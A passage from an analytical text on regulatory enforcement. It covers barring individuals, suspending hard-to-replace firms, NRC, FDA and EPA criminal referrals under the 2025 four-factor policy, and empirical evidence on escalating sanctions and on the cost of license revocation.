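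### Barring a person

A regulator can remove a dangerous manager without closing the business. Besides orders like the one against the manager at Titan Inspection, the NRC can require a licensee to retrain a worker or have someone independently check the worker's activities. The length of a bar depends on how serious the violation was and how senior the person is. It starts from five years when both are high, and in significant cases it can be permanent. Staff normally bar people who hold no NRC license only for deliberate misconduct. They typically take no action against a worker whose mistake came from poor training or procedures, which makes it harder for a company to blame a technician for management's failures.

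The NRC can also make a bar immediately effective. In January 2006 it barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years over statements the agency believed he knew were false. A licensing board set the order aside in 2009 because the staff had not proved that he knew, but by then he had been out of the industry for more than three years. The case for a fast hearing is stronger for a person than for a large firm, because a firm can borrow money to survive a mistaken suspension, while an engineer may never recover the lost years of a career.

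The FDA must permanently debar anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with the development or approval of a drug. A debarred person may not work in any capacity for a company that has an approved drug or has applied for one. The DEA has no equivalent order, but without a waiver from the agency, registrants may not give access to controlled drugs to an employee who has a drug felony conviction or has had a registration revoked.

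The health department can also bar people by excluding them from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs. Since these programs pay for so many medicines, few drug companies will employ an excluded executive. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), three former executives of Purdue Frederick, the company that marketed the opioid OxyContin, challenged a 12-year exclusion. They had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor that held them responsible for the company's misleading marketing because of their positions, but they had not admitted knowing about it. They argued that such an offense could not count as related to fraud.

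The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument because the facts behind the conviction involved fraud by the company. But it also ruled that the department had not adequately explained why it chose 12 years, much longer than in comparable cases. At least under this statute, an agency can therefore end an executive's career without proving personal knowledge, but it has to justify the length of the bar based on its own past decisions. Published ranges like the NRC's make that easier.

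### Firms that are hard to close

A suspension also harms the people who depend on the firm. The NRC's 2020 policy requires staff to consult the commissioners before any action that involves weighing the dangers of not operating a plant against the dangers of operating it. During severe weather, staff may decide not to enforce a license condition that would force a reactor to shut down, if they find that this will not reduce safety unacceptably. They normally still act on whatever caused the violation.

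Medicines can be even harder to replace than electricity. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found shredded records at a factory in India run by Intas, which made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. Intas stopped production there, and in 2023 American hospitals had to ration cancer treatment. The FDA then allowed imports from a Chinese manufacturer whose cisplatin it had not approved for the US market. When the agency bans imports from a foreign factory, it sometimes exempts medicines in short supply, so patients may keep receiving drugs from a factory whose other products it has banned.

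A firm's lawyers can exploit this hesitation. In 2009 Pfizer settled a case over the illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra. If the parent company had been convicted, federal health programs would have had to stop paying for all its medicines. Instead, a subsidiary that had sold no drugs pleaded guilty and was excluded from the programs.

Some firms are less indispensable than they seem. The government kept Peach Bottom's two large reactors shut for two years. This was expensive, but the region's customers still had electricity because the plant's operator could buy power from other plants through a regional pool. A regulator can find out in advance whether customers could manage without a particular firm by checking who else could supply them and how quickly.

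If a firm is hard to replace, the regulator can suspend part of its license. The DEA may limit a revocation to particular drugs, and the NRC can stop one activity at a site and leave the others running. A partial suspension works best when the dangerous activity is separate from the necessary one. It would not have helped at Peach Bottom, where the problem was the control room staff.

Regulators can also delay the date a suspension or revocation takes effect, as they did by 90 days for phenformin patients and for Morris & Dickson's customers. The delay gives buyers time to find alternatives, but it also gives the firm time to appeal and bargain, and it is hard to justify if the activity is an immediate danger. An agency would lose less leverage if it set a firm date and refused to reopen negotiations.

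A new owner can also take over the business. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the transfer of a reactor license without the NRC's written consent, so the agency can check a buyer's competence before it agrees. An owner that has to sell in a hurry takes a loss, but customers keep their supply. However, there may be no qualified buyer. Getting the NRC's consent also takes time, whereas the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can often arrange the sale of a bank over a weekend.

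Section 188 of the same act gives the NRC a more drastic option. If the agency has revoked a plant's license but finds that "public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep running, it can order the government to take possession and operate it. It must first consult the state or federal body that regulates the utility. The government can run the plant for as long as the need lasts or until a new license takes effect, and must pay the owner just compensation. Section 186 lets the NRC take back a former licensee's enriched uranium and plutonium. In cases of extreme importance to security or public safety, it also lets the NRC enter and run a plant before going through the usual procedures.

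In principle, section 188 lets the NRC revoke a company's license and keep its plant running, so the owner can't rely on the public's need for electricity to protect its license. But the NRC has apparently never used this power and is poorly placed to do so. Congress wrote the section in 1954 for the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned reactors and hired contractors to run them. When Congress split that commission in the 1970s, the NRC took over licensing but got no plants of its own. To use section 188, it would have to find an operator at short notice and then supervise a plant it was itself responsible for operating.

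Bank regulators can replace a failed bank's management and keep its business running. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation moved its business into a temporary bank, appointed a new chief executive and kept most of the staff at work until it sold the bank about two weeks later. A reactor could in theory be kept running the same way, since the NRC licenses control room operators individually and their licenses need not end with the company's. For the threat to be believable, though, the government would have to choose a replacement operator in advance, pay it to stay ready, and make an agency other than the NRC responsible for running the plant.

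## How a case reaches prosecutors

The NRC can revoke a reactor's license by its own order, but only the Department of Justice can bring criminal charges. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, by contrast, brings its own prosecutions over workplace accidents in England and Wales. Australia's tax office prosecutes only minor cases and passes the rest to a separate prosecutor, according to Valerie Braithwaite's *Criminal Prosecution Within Responsive Regulatory Practice* (2010). A separate prosecutor protects firms from an agency that has turned against them, but the agency then does not control one of the most severe sanctions for breaking its rules.

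### From an inspector to the Justice Department

Suppose an NRC inspector visits the construction firm with the soil-density gauge and finds a form recording a leak test on a day when, according to the firm's own logs, the gauge was at a job in another state. Inspectors check compliance but aren't responsible for proving intent, so the matter goes to the NRC's Office of Investigations, set up in 1982 and staffed with experienced federal criminal investigators. They interview the manager and the technicians, collect records, and decide whether the evidence supports an allegation of deliberate wrongdoing.

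The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes a recent case that began in much this way. An inspection found inconsistencies in a licensee's records of its yearly coordination with local police. Investigators concluded that the radiation safety officer had deliberately failed to coordinate with the police or keep the records.

Under a 1988 agreement between the NRC and the Justice Department, the office's director refers a case when the investigation is complete if there is enough evidence for a "reasonable suspicion" that somebody committed a crime (NRC 1988). This is a low threshold, about what police need to stop a person briefly in the street and less than they need to make an arrest. A referral is therefore far from a finding of guilt, and prosecutors exercise most of the judgment.

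The NRC has to alert prosecutors before its investigation ends in four situations:

- somebody has died or suffered serious injury;
- the case is likely to attract substantial national news coverage;
- there is evidence that someone is obstructing the investigation;
- investigators may need unusual methods that require the Justice Department's legal help.

The NRC must alert prosecutors early if it suspects a crime and wants to propose a civil penalty or act to protect the public. The NRC's own investigation normally continues.

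After a referral, the NRC normally has 45 days to tell prosecutors what civil action it plans, and prosecutors normally have 60 days to give a preliminary decision on whether the case deserves a criminal investigation. If they take the case, they can ask the NRC to lend them investigators and technical experts. If they decline, the NRC can ask them for any relevant information they may lawfully share and continue its own case.

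Prosecution is clearly rare at the NRC, which takes about 70 escalated actions a year. In fiscal year 2025 the office closed 62 investigations, each within 12 months, and the NRC mentions one prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act. A success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the annual report doesn't include the number of referrals, some of the investigations found no wrongdoing, and the prosecuted case may have started years earlier.

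The legal tests explain some of this. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while an agency generally only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. The NRC also counts careless disregard as willful, but careless disregard may not be enough for a conviction. Even deliberate misconduct often stays with the agency. In another of the office's cases, a senior reactor operator deliberately put inaccurate documents into his plant's corrective action program. The plant's owner negotiated a confirmatory order, and two former operators received notices of violation.

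### Criminal investigators at the FDA and the EPA

The FDA created its own Office of Criminal Investigations in the early 1990s, after a scandal in which generic drug makers bribed FDA reviewers and faked test data. Its agents carry guns, execute search warrants and make arrests, and they work separately from the staff who inspect factories. Their referrals also go to federal prosecutors. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency need not report a minor violation for prosecution if it believes a written warning will serve the public well enough.

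The EPA's criminal program dates from 1982, and Congress gave its agents full law enforcement powers in 1988, according to EPA's *Criminal Enforcement*. Under a 1994 policy, the agents look for cases that combine significant harm with culpable conduct, such as concealment, tampering with monitoring equipment or repeated violations. The program is much busier than the NRC's. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* lists 187 new cases and 156 defendants charged, the most since 2016. In one case that ended that year, a court fined the J.H. Baxter companies $1.5 million for illegally evaporating hazardous wastewater for years at a wood treatment plant in Oregon. It sentenced their president to 90 days in prison because he knew of the practice and lied to state regulators to hide it.

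### The four factors since 2025

Agencies now have common criteria for deciding which cases to refer. Executive Order 14294, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it federal policy to disfavor criminal enforcement of regulations and to focus on people who knew that their conduct was unlawful. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), an agency deciding whether to refer a violation should consider factors such as:

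1. the harm the alleged offense caused or risked;
2. what the defendant stood to gain;
3. whether the defendant had specialized knowledge or expertise, or held a license in a related industry;
4. any evidence that the defendant knew of the regulation or was generally aware that the conduct was unlawful.

The NRC adopted the list of four factors in June 2025 in its *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement*. The health department, which includes the FDA, published its version a day later, according to Reed Smith's *HHS Announces Policy on Criminal Referrals for Regulatory Violations*. The EPA followed on July 31 with the same factors, according to Williams Mullen's *EPA Issues New Criminal Prosecution Referral Policy*.

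For the forged leak test, some factors weigh against referral, since the missed test did little harm and saved the firm very little money. Others favor it, since the firm holds a license and the manager knew he was signing for a test that never took place. The NRC attached no weights to the factors, so its staff could reasonably decide either way. It has said that it will apply them consistently with the 1988 agreement, but the two do not fit together easily, because the agreement has the director refer any completed case that meets the threshold, while the factors give staff reasons to hold some back.

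At a licensing agency, the third factor rarely distinguishes one case from another, because nearly every defendant has a license or works for a firm that does. The fourth is easier to prove after a warning. A manager who has received a notice of violation can hardly claim not to have known the rule, so mild early sanctions also give the agency evidence for a later referral.

The four listed factors do not include a history of ignoring warnings, although a regulator practicing responsive regulation would look at that most closely. The SEC (2025) added it to its own version of the list, which covers repeat offenders and patterns of misconduct. The SEC also considers whether the Justice Department's involvement would give investors meaningful extra protection. Other agencies can consider the same things, since their four factors are only examples, but they would do better to add them to their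 lists.

The order most affects strict liability offenses, which require no guilty state of mind. Under it, agencies should consider civil measures for these offenses instead of prosecution. In one such case, the FDA wrote in 1970 to John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, about filthy conditions in its Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors then found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Prosecutors charged Park personally, and he was fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975 because his position gave him the power to prevent the violation.

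In May 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services listed 14 FDA regulations that carry criminal penalties (HHS 2026). Seven are strict liability offenses, and the rest require either an intent to defraud or mislead or a second conviction under the same act. The department plans to look for alternatives to strict liability and has not yet written its internal guidance on referrals. If it moves far from strict liability, the FDA will lose a way to pursue executives who ignore warnings but avoid learning the details.

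Environmental prosecutions may change less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws*, various environmental statutes make negligent violations a crime, and for some hazardous substances courts accept weaker proof of what the defendant knew. The EPA was still announcing such cases in September 2026, when an Ohio company pleaded guilty to negligent endangerment after a chemical release caused an explosion that killed a worker. It is too early to measure the order's effect, because criminal cases take years. Inside Climate News found that 75 percent of the 61 EPA criminal cases that courts decided in fiscal 2025 had begun before Trump's second term. Later years will be harder for outsiders to check because the EPA no longer publishes data on individual criminal cases, according to EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data.

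The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that it considers the same four factors when it decides whether to prosecute, so a case is now screened on them twice. Agencies have also published the lists of criminal regulations that the order required. The NRC released its list in April 2026, and the EPA followed on May 8, according to Liskow's *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026). The order strongly discourages prosecution for violating a regulation that is not listed, so if an agency leaves one out by mistake, violators may avoid prosecution until the next yearly update.

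The order has little effect on prosecutions for lying to the government, because it covers regulations that carry criminal penalties, and the general ban on false statements is a statute. Prosecutors could still use that statute, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, to charge the manager who forged the leak test. The order also exempts the enforcement of laws related to national security or defense, which may include some NRC rules on guarding nuclear material.

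### What a referral does to the other sanctions

A criminal referral can delay a regulator's other enforcement actions. Under the 1988 agreement, how freely the NRC can act depends on the type of action.

| What the NRC wants to do | What it owes the Justice Department |
|---|---|
| Act immediately because it doubts that an activity is safe | Notice beforehand if there is time, otherwise as soon as practicable |
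| Issue another kind of order | Consultation first, and as much accommodation as the action allows |
| Propose a civil penalty | A delay until prosecutors finish or consent, unless the legal deadline is close |

Prosecutors can also ask the NRC to seek a pause in its hearings if they support the request with affidavits or testimony. These priorities are sensible, since a dangerous plant should not keep running to protect a trial. But a firm under criminal investigation may wait years for a fine that would otherwise have come in months. The delay does little harm if prosecutors keep to the 60-day schedule and decline quickly.

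Parallel cases can also end in contradictory results. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC proposed a $5.45 million penalty against the operator, FirstEnergy, in 2005, and the next year the company agreed to pay $28 million in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company keeps its promises. In 2007 a jury convicted David Geisen, the engineer whom the NRC had barred for five years, of misleading the agency about the reactor's condition. Two years later an NRC licensing board set his bar aside, because the judge had told the jury that it could convict Geisen if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, while the NRC had accused him of knowing it. An agency that plans to rely on a conviction should word its own charges with the criminal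 case in mind.

Gathering evidence also becomes harder. A licensee has to show inspectors its records, and a company has no right against self-incrimination, but its employees do and can refuse to answer questions once they fear prosecution. The government must also avoid bringing a civil case just to gather evidence for a criminal one. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two executives, one of whom had answered the FDA's written questions in a civil case. The Court reasoned that he could have declined to answer, but suggested that it might have ruled differently if the government had brought the civil case solely to help the prosecution.

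The NRC can also share information with prosecutors more easily than they can share it with the NRC. Federal prosecutors usually present evidence of serious crimes to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in secret. If a witness there reveals a safety problem, prosecutors need a court's permission to tell the NRC. Under the agreement, they must promptly seek that permission for anything that may call for immediate action.

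The most serious drawback of criminal investigations may be that they discourage cooperation. Much of the NRC's system depends on workers logging their own mistakes, and they have less reason to do so if an entry might lead to a criminal investigation. Lawyers will advise a company under investigation to say as little as possible, which makes it harder for the agency to find out why something went wrong. Putting the investigators in a separate office helps inspectors keep their working relationships with a plant's staff, though the staff will know that inspectors pass on their suspicions.

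An agency also cannot openly bargain with the threat of criminal charges, because legal ethics rules in several states forbid lawyers to make such threats merely to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. A convicted company may lose its federal contracts or its place in federal health programs, so it may fight charges much harder than it would fight the fine alone.

### Above revocation, beside it or on a separate track

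John Braithwaite placed prosecution below license suspension and revocation, while Valerie Braithwaite, who studies tax compliance, puts it at the top of the tax authority's enforcement pyramid. They differ partly because a tax office has no license to take away.

The argument for ranking prosecution above revocation in a licensed industry is that only prosecution can put a person in prison, and it requires the strongest proof. Keeping it for last also saves prosecutors' time. But an agency that waits until everything else has failed may never reach prosecution. The criminologist Michael Levi complains that tax authorities settle serious frauds in private while the fraudsters carry on. Valerie Braithwaite agrees that many agencies have "pyramids without tops". She blames officials who follow a fixed sequence of steps, and she would let investigators with evidence of planned fraud start fairly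 high on the pyramid. To reach the top, she notes, an agency needs legal authority, political support, enough money and a case that justifies the effort. A US regulator also needs another department to agree to prosecute.

Treating prosecution as a parallel track to revocation avoids that dependence. Revocation removes a firm that is unfit to operate, while prosecution punishes a person or company for a crime. A regulator may need either without the other. An honest but incompetent operator should lose its license without anyone going to prison, and an employee at a competent plant may commit a crime that warrants prosecution but not revocation. The 1988 agreement already works roughly this way, because urgent safety action goes ahead whatever prosecutors decide. The weakness is that a firm can no longer tell from its position on the pyramid how close it is to a criminal case.

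A separate track for dishonesty would give firms a clearer signal and protect the records that every milder sanction depends on. The EPA justifies its criminal program partly by saying that it "protects the integrity of self-reported environmental data". In September 2026 it announced that the president of a Chicago company had been sentenced to more than six years for fabricating reports on asbestos removal that had exposed workers and the public to the debris.

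This track cannot be the only route to prosecutors, because honest carelessness can also kill people. Nor should regulators refer every lie. When a Southern Nuclear technician falsified surveys, a notice to the company was probably enough. Automatic referral would also discourage employees from admitting a false entry before it caused harm. Regulators should probably refer cases of serious deception, death or grave injury whenever the evidence supports it, however few warnings the firm has had, and keep revocation as the last step for firms that cannot or will not comply.

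Even then, a separate prosecutor may choose the easier cases. Australia increased its tax prosecutions from 121 in 2001–02 to 172 in 2003–04. A study that Valerie Braithwaite describes found that most of those prosecuted had low or middle incomes, and that one person waited five years for a summons after admitting an offense. Braithwaite thinks the prosecutors probably lacked the specialist knowledge to handle more than fairly simple evasion. The government later gave a group of agencies A$305 million over seven years to pursue wealthier evaders together. By February 2010 the agencies had charged 57 people, issued more than A$573 million in tax bills, and collected about A$174 million of that amount.

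## Does escalation improve compliance?

The case for an enforcement pyramid assumes that firms comply better when sanctions grow with repeated violations. The most ambitious test of that assumption is *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), which studies how the EPA and the states enforce the Clean Air Act against the worst offenders, labeled "high priority violators". These plants face more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs, and they lose the label only by resolving every outstanding violation.

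In 2011, someone at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the pressure caused a leak of benzene and other compounds. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, it paid double the fine because of its new status. It then made two investments in pollution controls and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

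### The trouble with comparing firms

One refinery is weak evidence, and simply comparing more plants would wrongly suggest that inspections and fines make compliance worse. Between 2007 and 2013, regulators inspected 8.5 percent of compliant plants in an average quarter, 23 percent of ordinary violators and 40 percent of high priority violators. They recorded new violations at 0.3 percent, 3 percent and 9 percent of these plants, respectively.

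Firms that have faced escalation violate more often than others because agencies escalate against firms that already behave badly. Suppose careful plants violate the rules in 1 percent of quarters and careless ones in 20 percent. The agency escalates against the careless plants, and their rate falls to 12 percent. Escalation has prevented 40 percent of their violations, but they still violate 12 times as often as the careful plants. Extra inspections widen the recorded gap further by uncovering violations that would otherwise go unnoticed.

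Comparing a plant's compliance before and after a sanction can mislead in the other direction. Agencies tend to step in after an unusually bad spell, and these spells often end on their own, so the sanction can get credit for a recovery it did not cause.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied American paper mills. In a simple regression, mills that had received a formal order or notice in the past year were significantly more likely to exceed their pollution limits. The link was no longer statistically significant once Shimshack and Ward controlled for each mill's average record and for regulators' tendency to inspect troubled mills.

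Choosing at random whom to sanction would avoid these problems, and the EPA did that with its letters to lead-paint contractors. But no agency is likely to choose at random which factories to punish severely, so research on harsher sanctions has to rely on statistical methods.

### Clean air without escalation

Blundell and colleagues modeled the decision each plant faces. They first used the records of 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries to estimate how likely regulators are to inspect a plant, fine it or change its status, given its record, region and industry.

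Blundell and colleagues then estimated what compliance costs the plants. In their model, a plant in violation decides every quarter whether to invest in repairs, and it invests when avoiding the enforcement it expects is worth more to it than the repair costs. Regulators escalate more steeply in some regions and industries than in others, so the timing of investments reveals how plants weigh repair costs against enforcement. They estimate that about 96 percent of plants behave as if an investment cost them as much as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000.

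Finally, they simulated the same plants under rules that regulators never adopted. In the main simulation, a repeat offender pays the same fine as a first-time violator in the same region and industry whose violations are likely to be equally serious. The high-priority label no longer imposes any burden of its own. They set the fines to keep the total that plants pay unchanged, so any change in pollution comes from how the fines are distributed rather than from the overall amount.

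Replacing escalation with a uniform fine raises the damage from air pollution by 164 percent. If the uniform fine is set high enough to keep pollution at its old level, plants pay 519 percent more in fines. The table shows averages per plant per quarter from the working paper, which put the two increases at 167 and 533 percent.

| Rules | Plants with high-priority status | Plants inspected each quarter | Fines | Pollution damage |
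|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.3% | 9.3% | $300 | $1.51 million |
| No escalation, same total fines | 30.1% | 20.2% | $300 | $3.97 million |
| No escalation, same pollution | 2.7% | 9.8% | $1,900 | $1.51 million |
| Fines doubled for high priority violators | 1.0% | 9.2% | $350 | $1.47 million |

Escalation reduces the total fines plants pay because those that repair promptly pay little, while the prospect of larger fines still pushes them to repair. It also sorts plants by repair costs that the regulator cannot see. Plants with cheap repairs make them early, and those with expensive repairs wait until the fines rise. A uniform fine that raises the same total is too low to make the second group repair, so these plants stay in violation and their number grows.

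The size of the effect depends heavily on this sorting. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants had the same costs, ending escalation raised pollution damage by only about a fifth, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no increase. They have good reason to prefer the version with different costs, which comes much closer to reproducing how often the same plants invest repeatedly. But a simulation in which 30 percent of plants are high priority violators is far from the data, where 1.5 percent are. A real regulator would probably change its rules long before violations reached that level.

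The simulations also keep the extra inspections for repeat offenders in every row of the table, so they measure the value of rising fines and of the label, but not of closer inspection. In the model, plants have no control over first violations and make decisions only once they are in violation. The results therefore show how escalation speeds up repairs, but not whether it prevents first violations.

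Steeper escalation adds little. In simulations, doubling the fines for high priority violators cuts pollution damage by less than 3 percent. Setting fines equal to the full damage from each violator's extra pollution, as economists often recommend, cuts it by 13 percent, but fines become 182 times as high as they are now. An agency that finds large fines politically or legally difficult has good reason to prefer the existing system.

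### How one fine affects other plants

A fine can also improve compliance at firms that never receive it. Shimshack and Ward followed 217 large pulp and paper mills. Between 1988 and 1996, 23 state and federal authorities imposed only 24 fines on these mills for excess discharges, averaging $48,000 each. The mills had to report their discharges every month whether or not an inspector came, so more inspections did not automatically produce more recorded violations. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present.

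In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 percent across all mills in the state. In the second year the reduction was about 27 percent. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbors, which brought the total first-year effect to about two-thirds. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. They argue that managers are unsure how strict their regulator is and learn from how it treats other mills.

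Violations were already rare, with just over 2 percent of mills breaking their limits in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction takes the rate below 1 percent. Twenty-four fines are also a small sample for such a large claim. A state might fine a mill as part of a wider crackdown, in which officials also telephone managers and tighten permits, and the whole effect would then be attributed to the fine. The study controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but a local crackdown that coincides with a fine is harder to rule out.

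The 44 formal orders and notices in the same data had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on anyone else. This is some evidence against a theory that relies on warnings, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected with so few cases. The mills also knew already that a regulator was watching them, unlike many of the lead-paint contractors.

In *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward found that many plants whose discharges were typically below the legal limit cut them further when regulators fined another plant.

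### Whom to threaten

If compliant firms respond to threats, a regulator may gain more by threatening them than by imposing more sanctions on its worst offenders. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, tested this with monthly data on large industrial plants under the Clean Water Act. They assumed that the agency wants as few violations as possible and that every penalty uses up staff time, legal budget and political goodwill.

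Suppose the agency wants each violation to carry an expected penalty of $10,000. It must then impose an average of $100,000 a year on a plant that violates its permit ten times a year, but only $10,000 on a plant that does so once. The threat is the same, but the agency has to carry it out ten times as often against the first plant, so threatening firms that rarely offend takes less enforcement work.

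Frequent violators did respond more strongly to a higher expected penalty. But maintaining that threat against them took much more enforcement effort, so an additional sanction prevented about ten times as many violations when used against infrequent violators. Shimshack and Ward conclude that regulators, who currently punish frequent violators far more severely, would get better compliance by shifting some enforcement toward infrequent violators. They do not claim that the result holds outside water pollution.

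This is the strongest contrary evidence on escalation, but it contradicts the Clean Air Act study less than it seems. It concerns additional punishment in a system that already escalates, and Blundell and colleagues also found that steeper escalation gained little. The main disagreement is over leniency toward first violations. In the Clean Air Act model, leniency does little harm because plants cannot do anything to avoid a first violation. In the water study, infrequent violators take more care when the threat rises. The paper mills and the over-compliance results suggest that firms do take such precautions, so leniency toward first offenders probably leads to some additional violations.

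An agency that worries mainly about disasters should give the water study less weight, because the study counts every violation equally. Repeated violations may show that a firm's managers cannot control a dangerous process. The regulator then needs to act against that firm, even if the same effort would prevent more violations elsewhere.

### Whether larger penalties do more

Escalation relies on harsher penalties changing behavior more than mild ones, but the evidence that they do is mixed. According to Scholz, workplaces became safer after the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) penalized them, but the size of the penalty made little difference. He thinks the penalties drew managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked and would have wanted to fix anyway. *Certainty of Punishment* reports that statistical studies of crime tend to find that the probability of punishment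 matters more than its severity, while laboratory experiments find the opposite.

Traffic fines allow cleaner tests because the fine rises once a driver passes a set speed. Drivers just above that speed are nearly identical to those just below it, so comparing them avoids the distortion caused by agencies pursuing the worst offenders. *Learning from Law Enforcement (2020)* used speed camera records for more than a million cars and found that receiving a ticket cut the rate of repeat offenses by 70 percent, while a higher fine had only a limited further effect.

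In Finland, speeding fines rise sharply and start to depend on the driver's income at more than 20 kilometers per hour over the limit. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found that larger fines reduced reoffending substantially, but only for a short time. Drivers also did not keep their speed just below the threshold, as they would have if they had weighed the costs carefully, so the steep rise in the penalty had no visible effect on drivers who had not yet experienced it.

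Large companies may well behave differently, since they employ lawyers to read the penalty tables. The results matter more for small licensees, such as clinics and weld inspectors, whose managers may not learn what the next sanction is until they receive it. A regulator can reduce this problem at almost no cost by stating in each notice what will happen after another violation.

### Whether firms see a responsive regulator

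None of the studies so far tests whether agencies follow the theory of responsive regulation. Nielsen and Parker (2009) examined this in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* by asking Australian businesses that had dealt with an enforcement agency how the agency had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation and how they had reacted in turn.

Nielsen and Parker tested two versions of responsive regulation, one based on tit-for-tat and the other on restorative justice, which tries to repair the harm and the relationship through discussion. They found little tit-for-tat in practice. Where it did occur, there was a little evidence that it improved firms' behavior and none that it improved their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that the restorative approach improved attitudes, but none that it improved behavior.

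A weak result was almost inevitable because agencies rarely use this approach, which leaves researchers few cases to study. The study also relies on firms' own accounts, and a manager who resented the investigation may remember a fair response as a harsh one. Still, it points to a practical problem, which is that escalation gives a firm no reason to change its conduct if the firm cannot tell that the agency's severity depends on that conduct.

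Parker and Nielsen reached a more favorable conclusion in related work on the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Firms that saw the commission as a threat managed their compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair did better still and had better attitudes toward the law. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that power works best when officials use it fairly, but only a minority of firms saw the commission as responsive. The causation may run the other way, since firms that comply have more pleasant dealings with regulators and may see them as fairer.

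### Combinations of sanctions

Most studies test one sanction at a time, but an enforcement pyramid uses several. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime and sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these.

Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues compare this with the "pulling levers" approach to gang violence and with responsive regulation, and they recommend consistent inspections along with cooperation or education.

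The review supports having a varied set of sanctions, but it does not show that starting with the mild ones is better than using them all at once. It looked at combinations of measures, and an agency that inspects, educates and fines a firm in the same month is combining measures without escalating. The review is therefore weaker evidence for responsive regulation than Braithwaite suggests when he lists it on his website as showing that the approach is effective.

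The underlying studies also define corporate crime in different ways, as Schell-Busey and colleagues acknowledge in their review. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, accepts that the studies have limits for most of the tests in the review. In its evidence map, 3ie, an organization that assesses research on public programs, rates its confidence in the review as low.

### Persuasion first, revocation last

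The evidence is best for fines, in the middle of the pyramid, because agencies impose enough of them for researchers to count. There is much less evidence for persuasion, and the best of it comes from another of Scholz's studies of workplace safety. OSHA offices and their state counterparts enforce the same kind of rules in different ways. Those that cooperated with firms, punishing less often but more heavily, reduced injuries more than those that relied on routine deterrence. The cooperative approach is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. But nobody assigned the strategies at random, and the places that chose cooperation may already have had better-run workplaces or more trusting employers.

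The Clean Air Act study supports mild early fines, which differ from persuasion because an ordinary violator still faces closer inspection and may have to pay. None of these studies can establish whether a friendly start makes the later steps more effective. To test this, an agency could take firms with a similar first violation, randomly give some a friendly letter and others a small fine, and then escalate in the same way against any that offended again. The test would carry little risk if it were limited to minor violations.

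Revocation is even harder to study. The pollution studies cover inspections, orders and fines, and regulators almost never terminate a pollution permit. Blundell and colleagues could estimate the effect of heavier fines only because regulators had imposed some. To estimate the effect of losing a license, researchers need industries where regulators have revoked some.

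## Does losing the license deter more than prison?

License revocations and prison sentences for breaking safety rules are both too rare for much statistical study. A comparison has to rest on how severe, likely and swift each sanction is and who bears it, along with a few large cases and some research on how managers think.

License revocation and prison affect different people. When a regulator stops a business from operating, the owners lose money and the staff may lose their jobs, even if they did nothing wrong. Prison affects only the few managers whom prosecutors can prove guilty, and it costs the owners almost nothing.

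### What a day of shutdown costs

A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts. If its electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, its output is worth $40,000 an hour, or $960,000 a day. Shutting it down saves some fuel, but most of the owner's costs, such as wages and debt, continue. The table converts some NRC penalties, and one criminal settlement, into operating time at that price.

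| Payment | Amount | Equivalent output |
|---|---|---|
| All penalties the NRC proposed in 2025 | $203,400 | 5 hours |
| Average yearly total, 2021 to 2025 | $311,400 | 8 hours |
| Legal maximum for one violation on one day | $372,240 | 9 hours |
| NRC penalty over the Davis-Besse reactor, 2005 | $5.45 million | 6 days |
| Criminal settlement over Davis-Besse, 2006 | $28 million | 29 days |

The yearly average comes from Morgan Lewis, which says penalties were high in 2021 because several went to reactors. All the 2025 penalties went to other licensees, so a reactor owner had even less reason to worry about fines than the table suggests.

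The cost of a shutdown depends on the price of electricity. At $80 per megawatt-hour the reactor loses twice as much, while at $20 it may barely cover its running costs. An owner already considering closing the plant has little to fear from an order to close it.

### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse reactor shut down for refueling on February 16, 2002. After workers found the hole in its lid, the plant did not get permission to restart for more than two years. Its owner, FirstEnergy, reported $524 million of extra spending on replacement power and maintenance in 2002 and 2003, plus $84 million of capital spending. That is $608 million in total, or about $800,000 a day. The delays also contributed to a cut in the company's credit rating.

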